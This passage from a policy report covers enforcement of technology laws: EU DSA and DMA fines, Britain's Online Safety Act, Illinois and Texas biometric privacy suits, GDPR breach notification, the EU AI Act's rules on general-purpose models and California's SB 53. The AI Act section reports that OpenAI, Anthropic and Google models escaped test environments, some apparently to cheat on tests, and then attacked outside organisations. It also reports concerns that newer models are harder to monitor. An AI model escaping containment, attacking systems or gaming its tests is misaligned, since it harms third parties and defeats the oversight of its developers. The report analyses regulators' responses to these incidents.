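The X case may have lost more time. It was the most advanced DSA investigation in July 2024, according to Euronews (2024), yet the fine came almost 17 months after the preliminary findings. The same step took 10 months for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that officials had held back the X decision during the trade talks, but the Commission denied any connection.

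Pressure cannot account for all of those 17 months, since the first six passed before Trump took office. This was also the first DSA fine, so officials had good reason to prepare for an appeal. Pressure probably delayed the fine by a few months, but two comparison cases are too few to measure the delay.

Difficulty of proof does not explain the length of Google's DMA case as well, because the DMA's conduct rules leave less to argue about than the duty to manage systemic risks. The case took 28 months, while the cases against Apple and Meta, which began on the same day, ended in 13, close to the DMA's target of 12. Google changed some of its practices during the case, as the Commission acknowledged (Rao, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*, 2026), and negotiating over each change takes time. In April 2026, Greer confirmed that the United States was discussing the DMA with the Commission,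 "really for the first time ever" (ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). Those talks may have slowed the decision, but the dates alone are not enough to establish this.

### Has it made fines smaller?

Before the 2025 decisions on Apple and Meta, Reuters reported that the Commission planned modest fines, partly to avoid provoking Trump. The Commission said it had considered how serious the breaches were and how long they had lasted. Both explanations could be true. The DMA had applied for only about a year, and regulators often start with low fines under a new law.

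The shares in the table do not show whether pressure reduced the fines, and if it did, the effect was inconsistent. Google, Apple and Meta each paid 2.5 percent of the maximum fine or less, while the two Chinese marketplaces paid about 7 percent, but for breaking a different law. X, whose owner had the closest political ties to Washington, may have paid about 85 percent of its maximum. Google's fine in 2026 was a larger share of the maximum than Apple's or Meta's the year before, despite another year of threats.

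A better test would compare similar breaches of the same law by American and other companies. Six fines are too few for that, and the Commission does not publish a formula that would show what a company should have paid. Without such a formula, nobody can rule out that the Commission lowered an individual fine.

A low fine also matters less if the company changes its conduct. Apple revised its App Store terms after its fine, and Meta agreed to offer EU users a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026. Google had 60 days to comply with the decision against it or risk further penalties of up to 5 percent of its global daily revenue.

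### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain has a similar law but a smaller market, and its communications regulator, Ofcom, has had trouble with foreign services that refuse to comply. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. Ofcom began enforcing the act's main duties in 2025 and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

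Ofcom moved quickly, opening investigations into more than 90 services by January 2026, many of them small pornography sites. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering requests for information. It then fined the operator of a site that makes fake nude images £50,000 for lacking age checks. In December it fined AVS Group, a pornography company based in Belize, £1 million. The 4chan fine was about 0.1 percent of the £18 million limit, and the AVS Group fine was about 5.6 percent.

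Imposing these fines was easier than collecting them. 4chan's lawyer said the company would not pay. It had already sued Ofcom in a US court in August 2025, arguing that the British law violated its right to free speech. US courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' penalties, so a company with no staff or property in Britain can ignore a fine. Its expected penalty is therefore close to zero, whatever the legal maximum.

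Large platforms cannot do this as easily, because they have British offices, advertisers and income. They depend more on good relations with the government, but political support in their home countries has not stopped Ofcom from investigating them. In January 2026 Ofcom began investigating X over Grok's sexualised images, two weeks before the EU did, although American officials had warned against punishing the company.

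If a service refuses to pay, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site or payment companies to stop serving it. Some foreign services have blocked British users themselves. Blocking removes most of the British audience without any payment from abroad, although users can still get in with a virtual private network.

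## Which technology laws kept their force, and why?

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 is one of the most expensive privacy laws in the United States to break, although no regulator enforces it. The law covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, face or hand. Before a company collects such data, it must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written release. If it doesn't, they can sue. Texas and Washington passed laws on the same subject but left enforcement to the state attorney general.

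### Three states and one kind of data

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law dates from | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Duty before collection | Written notice and a written release | Notice and consent, in any form | Notice, consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
| Who can sue | Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Amount at stake | $1,000 for negligence, $5,000 for recklessness or intent | Up to $25,000 per violation | Up to $7,500 per violation |
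| Cases | Well over a thousand, with no official count | A handful | None widely reported |
| Largest payment | $650 million (Facebook, 2021) | $1.4 billion (Meta, 2024) | None known |

The two largest payments both came from Facebook for much the same conduct, using face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photos. They were also similar relative to population, at roughly $51 per Illinois resident and $45 per Texas resident. The Illinois money went to the users who filed claims and to their lawyers, while the Texas money went to the state.

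Companies also treat the states differently. When Amazon's doorbell business, Ring, launched a feature in December 2025 that recognises familiar visitors, it left out Illinois and Texas but included Washington. People elsewhere have sued over the feature under more general laws. Kimery (2026) reports in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* that the companies argue such laws cannot create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise.

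The right to sue explains only part of the difference. Washington's law is narrower: it excludes data generated from photographs and most uses for security, so a case like the one against Facebook might have failed there whoever brought it. Illinois also has many lawyers who specialise in class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Nor did the right to sue lead to early enforcement in Illinois, where the first cases came in 2015, seven years after the law passed.

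### How Illinois courts enlarged the law

Most of the suits followed *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice or release, and his mother sued. The park argued that he had suffered no harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he did not need to show harm, because a violation of his statutory rights was enough to make him "aggrieved". The ruling removed the hardest thing to prove in most privacy cases. A lawyer could now win by showing that a company had scanned people and had no signed releases.

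In 2023 the same court enlarged the sums at stake. It gave people five years to sue, and in *Cothron v. White Castle* it held that a company commits a new violation with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its workers scan their fingerprints to use its computers. For an employee who scans a finger at the start and end of each shift, 250 days a year, the claim over five years would be

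2 × 250 × 5 × $1,000 = $2.5 million,

even if the employer was merely negligent. White Castle estimated its own exposure at $17 billion, according to DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

The judges saw the danger of what they called "annihilative liability" but left the legislature to address it. They also noted that damages are discretionary, so a trial judge could award less. White Castle eventually settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before legal fees. The company was therefore never likely to pay $17 billion, but the figure gave businesses a powerful argument for changing the law.

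### The 2024 amendment

The Illinois General Assembly responded in August 2024 with *Public Act 103-0769*. Under the act, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data by the same method commits a single violation, for which that person can recover once. A similar rule covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient. A worker could still have one claim for collection and another for disclosure. For the employee in the example above, the collection claim falls from $2.5 million to $1,000.

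The amendment also let companies obtain releases by electronic signature, but it left the main duties unchanged. An unsuccessful Illinois General Assembly bill from the same session would have gone much further, exempting many biometric time clocks, giving people only one year to sue and allowing companies 30 days to fix a violation first.

This diluted the law, because the same breach now costs far less, but the change is easy to defend. Few people would argue that a missing form should cost an employer $2.5 million per worker. The change also shows how strong enforcement can provoke dilution. For years the law cost companies little, so they had little reason to lobby against it, but by 2024 thousands of ordinary employers faced claims that could bankrupt them. Texas also narrowed its law after its own large settlement, with a 2025 statute that exempted much of the biometric data used to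 develop AI systems, unless the system is meant to identify particular people.

### Does the cut apply to pending cases?

Illinois lawmakers did not say whether the limit applied to people who had already sued. Federal trial judges disagreed on this question, and three cases reached the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. One came from Reginald Clay, a truck driver who had to scan his fingerprints at Union Pacific's rail facilities. At the hearing, a judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change" (Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*).

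Under Illinois law, an amendment applies to pending cases if it changes procedure or remedies, but not if it changes substantive rights. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit treated the 2024 cut in damages under the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) as a change to remedies and applied it to pending cases. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the legislature had rewritten the section on damages but not the section on companies' duties, and that plaintiffs had never been entitled to a particular sum because judges had always had discretion over damages.

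Illinois courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, and no Illinois appellate court had ruled on whether the BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared. The Seventh Circuit's ruling may send some cases to state court, because federal courts generally take class actions of this kind only if more than $5 million is at stake, and a claim for 2,000 workers at $1,000 each totals $2 million.

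Lawyers expect settlements to shrink (Law360, 2026, *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026*), but companies are still paying. Workers at one logistics firm can claim about $964 each for hand or fingerprint scans at a time clock (Levine, 2026, *ITS Technologies BIPA Settlement*), which is close to the full amount for a negligent violation. Clay's case continues and may cover thousands of drivers (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*).

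Very large claims also survive if enough people are affected. Apple faces a suit over face scans in its Photos app that could cost it up to $32.5 billion (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). That is $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, about half the population of Illinois. In October a judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*). Apple would probably pay much less, as White Castle did.

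### Why Texas waited 13 years

The Texas attorney general first sued under the state's biometric law in February 2022, when Ken Paxton brought a case against Meta. By then, Facebook had been suggesting photo tags for more than a decade, and throughout that time the law had allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2025 to settle Texas claims over biometric data, location tracking and private browsing.

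Outside lawyers explain Texas's decision to sue Meta better than extra staff do. Two private firms, Keller Lenkner and McKool Smith, worked on the case for the state, so Texas could sue without first building a large department of its own. The firms also had a model to follow, because Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million in Illinois over the same feature. Extra staff cannot explain the decision because Paxton announced a dedicated privacy team in June 2024, more than two years after the case began and only a month before it ended.

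Political will probably mattered as well, because an attorney general still had to choose to sue after outside counsel made the case affordable and events in Illinois made it look winnable. Paxton had been attorney general since 2015 and had left the law unused for seven years. But by 2020 he was suing Google over its advertising business, and confronting large technology companies had become popular with Republican voters. He filed the Meta case two weeks before a contested primary election. The dates are consistent with both the political explanation and the practical one.

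The payments did not directly end the practice. In November 2021, three months before Texas sued, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. A federal judge had approved the Illinois settlement earlier that year, although an appeal was still pending, so private litigation may have contributed to the decision, but Facebook cited wider social concerns and unclear rules. Disputes over Meta's use of faces continued after the payments. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes a new suit that accuses Meta of extracting biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photos.

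The clearest sign that Texas's law deters companies is Ring's decision to leave the state out. The law's text had barely changed by then, but companies had seen how much a violation could cost.

### The case against private suits

Critics of BIPA say that it mainly punishes paperwork errors. Many of the suits concern time clocks, whose purpose is obvious to users, and under *Rosenbach* people can collect damages even if they lost nothing. The statute also lets an employer make the release a condition of employment, so a worker who objects to the scanner may gain only a form to sign. Supporters can reply that a stolen fingerprint can't be replaced, and that harm from it may appear years later, when nobody can trace it to one employer.

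Critics also say that lawyers gain the most. In the Facebook case, they received $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the settlement. Claimants got roughly $400 each, more than most people ever receive from a privacy case. Other settlements pay less. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, agreed to pay $3.75 million, or about $150 per claimant (Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026)).

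One unusual example is Clearview AI, which copies photographs from public websites and sells a search engine for faces. It could not afford a large payment, so in the proposed settlement it offered the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in itself, worth about $51.75 million on paper. The victims would therefore have profited if the company they were suing grew. Lawyers could have taken up to 39.1 percent of the settlement, or roughly $20 million, and state attorneys general objected that the victims would get no immediate cash (National Law Review). The lawyers would have been paid only when the victims were.

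In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval of the Clearview settlement because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the victims who would get the least. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one (Hamilton, 2026, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). None of the eight original representatives of the victims had agreed to the deal, and lawyers had replaced them with four others. The court did not object to the stake itself or to the absence of new limits on Clearview's business.

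An earlier private case did change Clearview's conduct. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union won a settlement that permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. Hamilton notes that Clearview's only customers since the settlement, if not earlier, have been government agencies and their contractors. So a right to sue can achieve a great deal without large payments if the plaintiffs want a court order more than money. Class-action lawyers who earn a percentage of the payout have less reason to seek such an order.

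### A simple duty that companies perform

Breach notification under the GDPR is Europe's best example of a legal duty that companies widely perform. A company that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counted an average of 443 notices a day across the European Economic Area and the UK in the year to late January 2026, up 22 percent from 363. The average had never exceeded 400 in earlier editions of the survey.

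Reporting is cheap compared with most duties in technology law, and a company that stays silent takes a risk, because stolen records may turn up for sale. But the number of notices does not show how many breaches go unreported, since nobody knows the total. The rates per 100,000 people suggest that many do:

| Country | Notices per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 223.79 |
| Denmark | 167.12 |
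| Germany | 40.97 |
| France | 13.65 |
| Italy | 4.04 |
| Romania | 1.37 |

Dutch organisations are unlikely to suffer 163 times as many breaches per person as Romanian ones. If every country reported at the Dutch rate, regulators would receive about 3,200 notices a day, seven times the actual number. But the Dutch may report many trivial incidents, and DLA Piper had to extrapolate some countries' figures, including the Dutch ones, from incomplete data.

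A company that never looks for intruders may also comply without reporting anything, because the 72-hour deadline starts only when it becomes aware of a breach. Breach notices don't reveal weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited. Germany's federal regulator fined a telecoms company €30 million over flaws in how it verified customers, after an investigation that began without any complaint or notified breach.

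The volume of breach notices has become an argument for changing the duty to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies notify regulators only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, and within 96 hours instead of 72. DLA Piper thinks regulators understandably want to "stem the flood" and concentrate on serious incidents. A higher threshold would reduce notices even if breaches were just as common, so a later fall in notices would not show that security had improved.

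### What the stronger laws have in common

BIPA and the breach notification duty both have a clear trigger. An employer knows when it is about to install a fingerprint scanner, and a security team knows when it has found a breach. But a clear trigger isn't enough on its own, because the Texas law had one too and went unused for 13 years. It isn't always necessary either. Amazon began asking Europeans for consent to targeted advertising under a much vaguer rule, before a court annulled its fine.

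A law is also easier to enforce when people outside the company can see the breach. A worker knows whether she scanned her finger and whether she signed a consent form, whereas a job applicant in New York seldom learns how much a hiring tool's score counted. BIPA is much weaker when the technology is hidden inside a device. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). Journalists can sometimes expose a hidden breach. Few people knew that Clearview had their photographs until The New York Times reported on the company in January 2020, and lawsuits soon followed.

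Having more than one possible enforcer protects a law from an official who lacks money or interest, though Texas won the largest settlement with only one enforcer. The GDPR lets people sue for compensation as well as complain to a regulator, but Ireland's Supreme Court has described the likely awards for distress as "very, very modest". Claimants also have to prove that they suffered fear or annoyance and that the breach caused it. BIPA sets fixed sums, so claimants don't have to prove this, and a lawyer can add up the claims of thousands of people before deciding whether to bring a case.

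Large penalties matter only if someone can collect them. Several European regulators have penalised Clearview, but it has no presence in the EU, and DLA Piper calls enforcement a continuing challenge. Even in the United States, the mediator in the class action against Clearview said that the company could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions.

A duty can also work without frequent fines if compliance costs little. The Netherlands has the highest rate of breach notices in Europe, although its regulator had one of the lowest rates of fines in noyb's figures. The penalty needed therefore depends on the cost of compliance. A consent form costs an employer almost nothing, so a modest risk of a lawsuit should be enough. Clearview, by contrast, would have to give up its product to satisfy its critics, and it has conceded only what a court order or a new state law required.

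## How is the EU enforcing its rules on general-purpose AI models?

The AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but did not change its rules on general-purpose AI models. The Act uses this term for models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It acts through its AI Office, which sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. By early December it had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

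### What the Act requires of providers

Every provider must document how its model works, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls in this class. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a training-data summary, but not whether it has done enough to stop its model from helping hackers.

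Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extra time matters less for frontier models, which companies replace every few months.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

The Act gives little detail on how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to supply that detail. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

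Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that explains how it will test its models and how much risk it will accept. For each new model, it sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to fifteen for some other harms.

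The experts published three drafts before the final code, weakening some demands and strengthening others. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. By the third draft, the compulsory list had shrunk to four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The final code also dropped the third draft's provision for companies to check whether datasets gathered by others respected copyright holders' wishes. The third draft called only for "reasonable efforts" to avoid copying from piracy sites, but the final code requires signatories to exclude them. It also requires signatories to consider whether their models create systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights.

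A draft has no legal force, so a measure that is dropped between drafts does not by itself dilute the Act. The narrower list of risks comes closest to diluting it. The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights, but a signatory now has considerable freedom to conclude that its model poses no such risk.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. All of them have the same duties under the Act, but a company that has not signed must show that it complies in another way. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that the Commission promises signatories more trust, and that other providers can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. Under the Act, the Commission must also consider a company's commitments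 under the code when it sets a fine. Unlike following an official EU standard, signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

### What the AI Office can do

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an interface or to its source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
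| 93 | Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The €15 million limit matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3 percent of €500 million is €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent limit to both.

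Luxembourg's regulator overlooked the need to show fault when it fined Amazon under the GDPR. Article 101 of the AI Act states this requirement explicitly, so the AI Office knows from the start that it must show at least negligence. That could still be difficult where it is unsettled what a duty requires. The code of practice should help, because a company that breaks its own written commitment can hardly claim that it did not know what to do.

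The AI Office can appoint outside experts, including members of its scientific advisory panel, for an evaluation under Article 92. The panel can also issue an alert about a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model even if no company has reported a problem.

### How a case can end without a finding of breach

The AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it demands access to a model or orders corrective measures. If the Office suspects that a company tests its models without isolating them properly, the company might offer to cut off internet access during dangerous tests and let outsiders check the arrangements. Under Article 93, the Commission can make such an offer legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action, without deciding whether the company broke the law.

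Commitments here have much the same advantages and drawbacks as settlements under the GDPR and commitments under the Digital Services Act, though speed matters more because a model may be obsolete before a contested case ends. The Digital Services Act expressly allows fines for breaking a binding commitment, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not list this as a separate ground, so the Commission might have to prove a breach of the underlying duty to fine a company that breaks one.

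Most contact between the AI Office and providers is even less formal. During the year before it could impose fines, the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce risks. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official European Commission FAQ, calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice". It adds that in one important way "nothing changes in August", because the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify, with formal powers available where talking is not enough.

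The AI Office's structured dialogues with providers are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they change anything. Christoph thinks providers will judge from the outcome of the first ones how far the Office is willing to confront them.

### The first information requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know, although the firm also gains business when providers worry about enforcement. Other reports give later dates, but those are when the news came out. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission confirmed them on 1 September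 (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)).

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, that figure refers to companies asked about copyright. A smaller, unnamed group of leading developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler describes the questions for systemic-risk models as additional, which suggests that the smaller group was mostly part of the larger one.

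Virkkunen said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had apparently failed to publish a simple document or reply to their regulator. This is some of the best available evidence of an enforcement gap under the Act, but some of the companies may offer only models old enough to have until 2027 to comply, and the number does not show how many companies did publish a summary.

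These requests also have limited force, because the Commission must send another before it can fine a company for ignoring the first, according to Euractiv. Some leading developers received no security questions because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That may be a sensible way to save staff time, but it leaves no formal record of what those companies promised.

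### Do the rules cover a model that escapes during testing?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic then said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

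The Commission's public tone hardened. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

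The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies' safety practices have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

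If the Commission goes ahead, it will have to show that the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the companies can argue that this covers an accident in an internal test. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. Gori says experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing.

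The Commission says providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This fits the purpose of the risk duties, since a company that waited until release would be too late to prevent a theft or an escape before then. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though a test that reaches the real world by accident does not clearly count as such testing.

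The Commission's position looks strongest if the model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, because the exemption would then be hard to invoke. If the company never released the model, the Commission would need a court to accept its broad reading. A narrow ruling would dilute the Act's coverage of the most capable models, which developers often use internally before selling them.

In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. A missing report is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, as the German fine against Facebook showed. But the incident happened before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI might argue that it cannot be punished for missing the original deadline.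 The Commission could reply that the failure continued after 2 August.

Even if the Act applies, its strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the European market, may not be suitable because it does not stop a company in California from running the model internally. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and moved to another. He would rather regulators spell out what they can require to prevent the next incident, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

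### Staff and new tasks

In late July 2026, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI safety team, probably the same unit, had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The AI Office had 145 staff, but many worked on other tasks.

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Comparing this with the evaluation unit alone makes the shortage look too large, because supervision also needs lawyers and case handlers. The safety and compliance teams together had 72 people. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, and if they all went to this work the total would be

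72 + 38 = 110,

or about two thirds of what Pour Demain recommends. These posts still depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and not everyone in the compliance team works on general-purpose models.

The AI Omnibus also gives the Office more to supervise. According to Christoph, who wrote while lawmakers were still negotiating the text, the Office would become the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT falls into the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. National authorities would otherwise have supervised many of these products.

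Central supervision avoids 27 different readings of the law, and an official who already knows a model should need less time to examine a chatbot built on it. But a chatbot has millions of users who can complain, and some complaints will have little to do with systemic risk. Much of the extra work will come only when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Some could come sooner because the new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images applies from 2 December 2026 (the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

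### Should the early record inspire confidence?

The EU's system avoids some of the GDPR's worst problems. One body enforces the rules, so no company can benefit from having its headquarters in a country with a cautious regulator. There are also few providers to oversee. The Office has 72 staff and about 30 companies to question, while data protection authorities face many thousands of complaints. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal failures that outsiders would not notice.

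The Office first used its power to request information just 22 days after gaining that power, and most of the August questions were not a response to a particular incident. Christoph had argued in May that early requests to many providers would make supervision routine and expose problems before they became accepted practice. The October requests are also encouraging because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, and signing evidently did not protect them once the Office thought their voluntary answers were inadequate.

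It is less clear that the Office can go further. A request for information takes little work, but a case against a frontier developer could occupy many of its specialists for years. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy group, told Soares in July that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources, expertise and political backing.

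The preference for dialogue is harder to judge. Dialogue may be the quickest way to improve safety at a company that wants to comply, and the AI Office probably learns things from it that no company would put in a formal reply. But it also lets a company stall by answering slowly or incompletely. Three Digital Services Act cases that ended in fines took 19 to 28 months. If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, a fine would come between August 2028 and May 2029, when the models involved would probably have been out of use for years.

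Better evidence would help more than larger fines at this stage. Pour Demain and other groups point out in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Under Article 92, the Office could already do part of this by having its own experts repeat a company's tests. The Commission said in December that it had so far only sent requests for information in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

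## What have the first tests of US state frontier AI laws shown?

California's law on frontier AI developers took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before the European Commission could fine a model provider. Two disputes have tested it since. First, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards it had promised. Later, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. The attorney general is now suing OpenAI over the break-in under much older, more general laws.

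### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million.

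A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, and manages models that only its own staff use. The statute lists ten such topics but sets no minimum standard for any of them. As a result, a developer that promises outside tests before every release breaks the law if it skips them, while one that promises only to consider such tests can skip them legally.

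The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

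Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

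Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that cap is 0.2 percent of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum for a company of that size is €15 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

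*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains this design. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies check what the developers say, and both disputes so far have been about this checking.

### What lawmakers gave up before the vote

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 1047 would have required frontier companies to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits, and maintain a kill switch. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected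 that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security".

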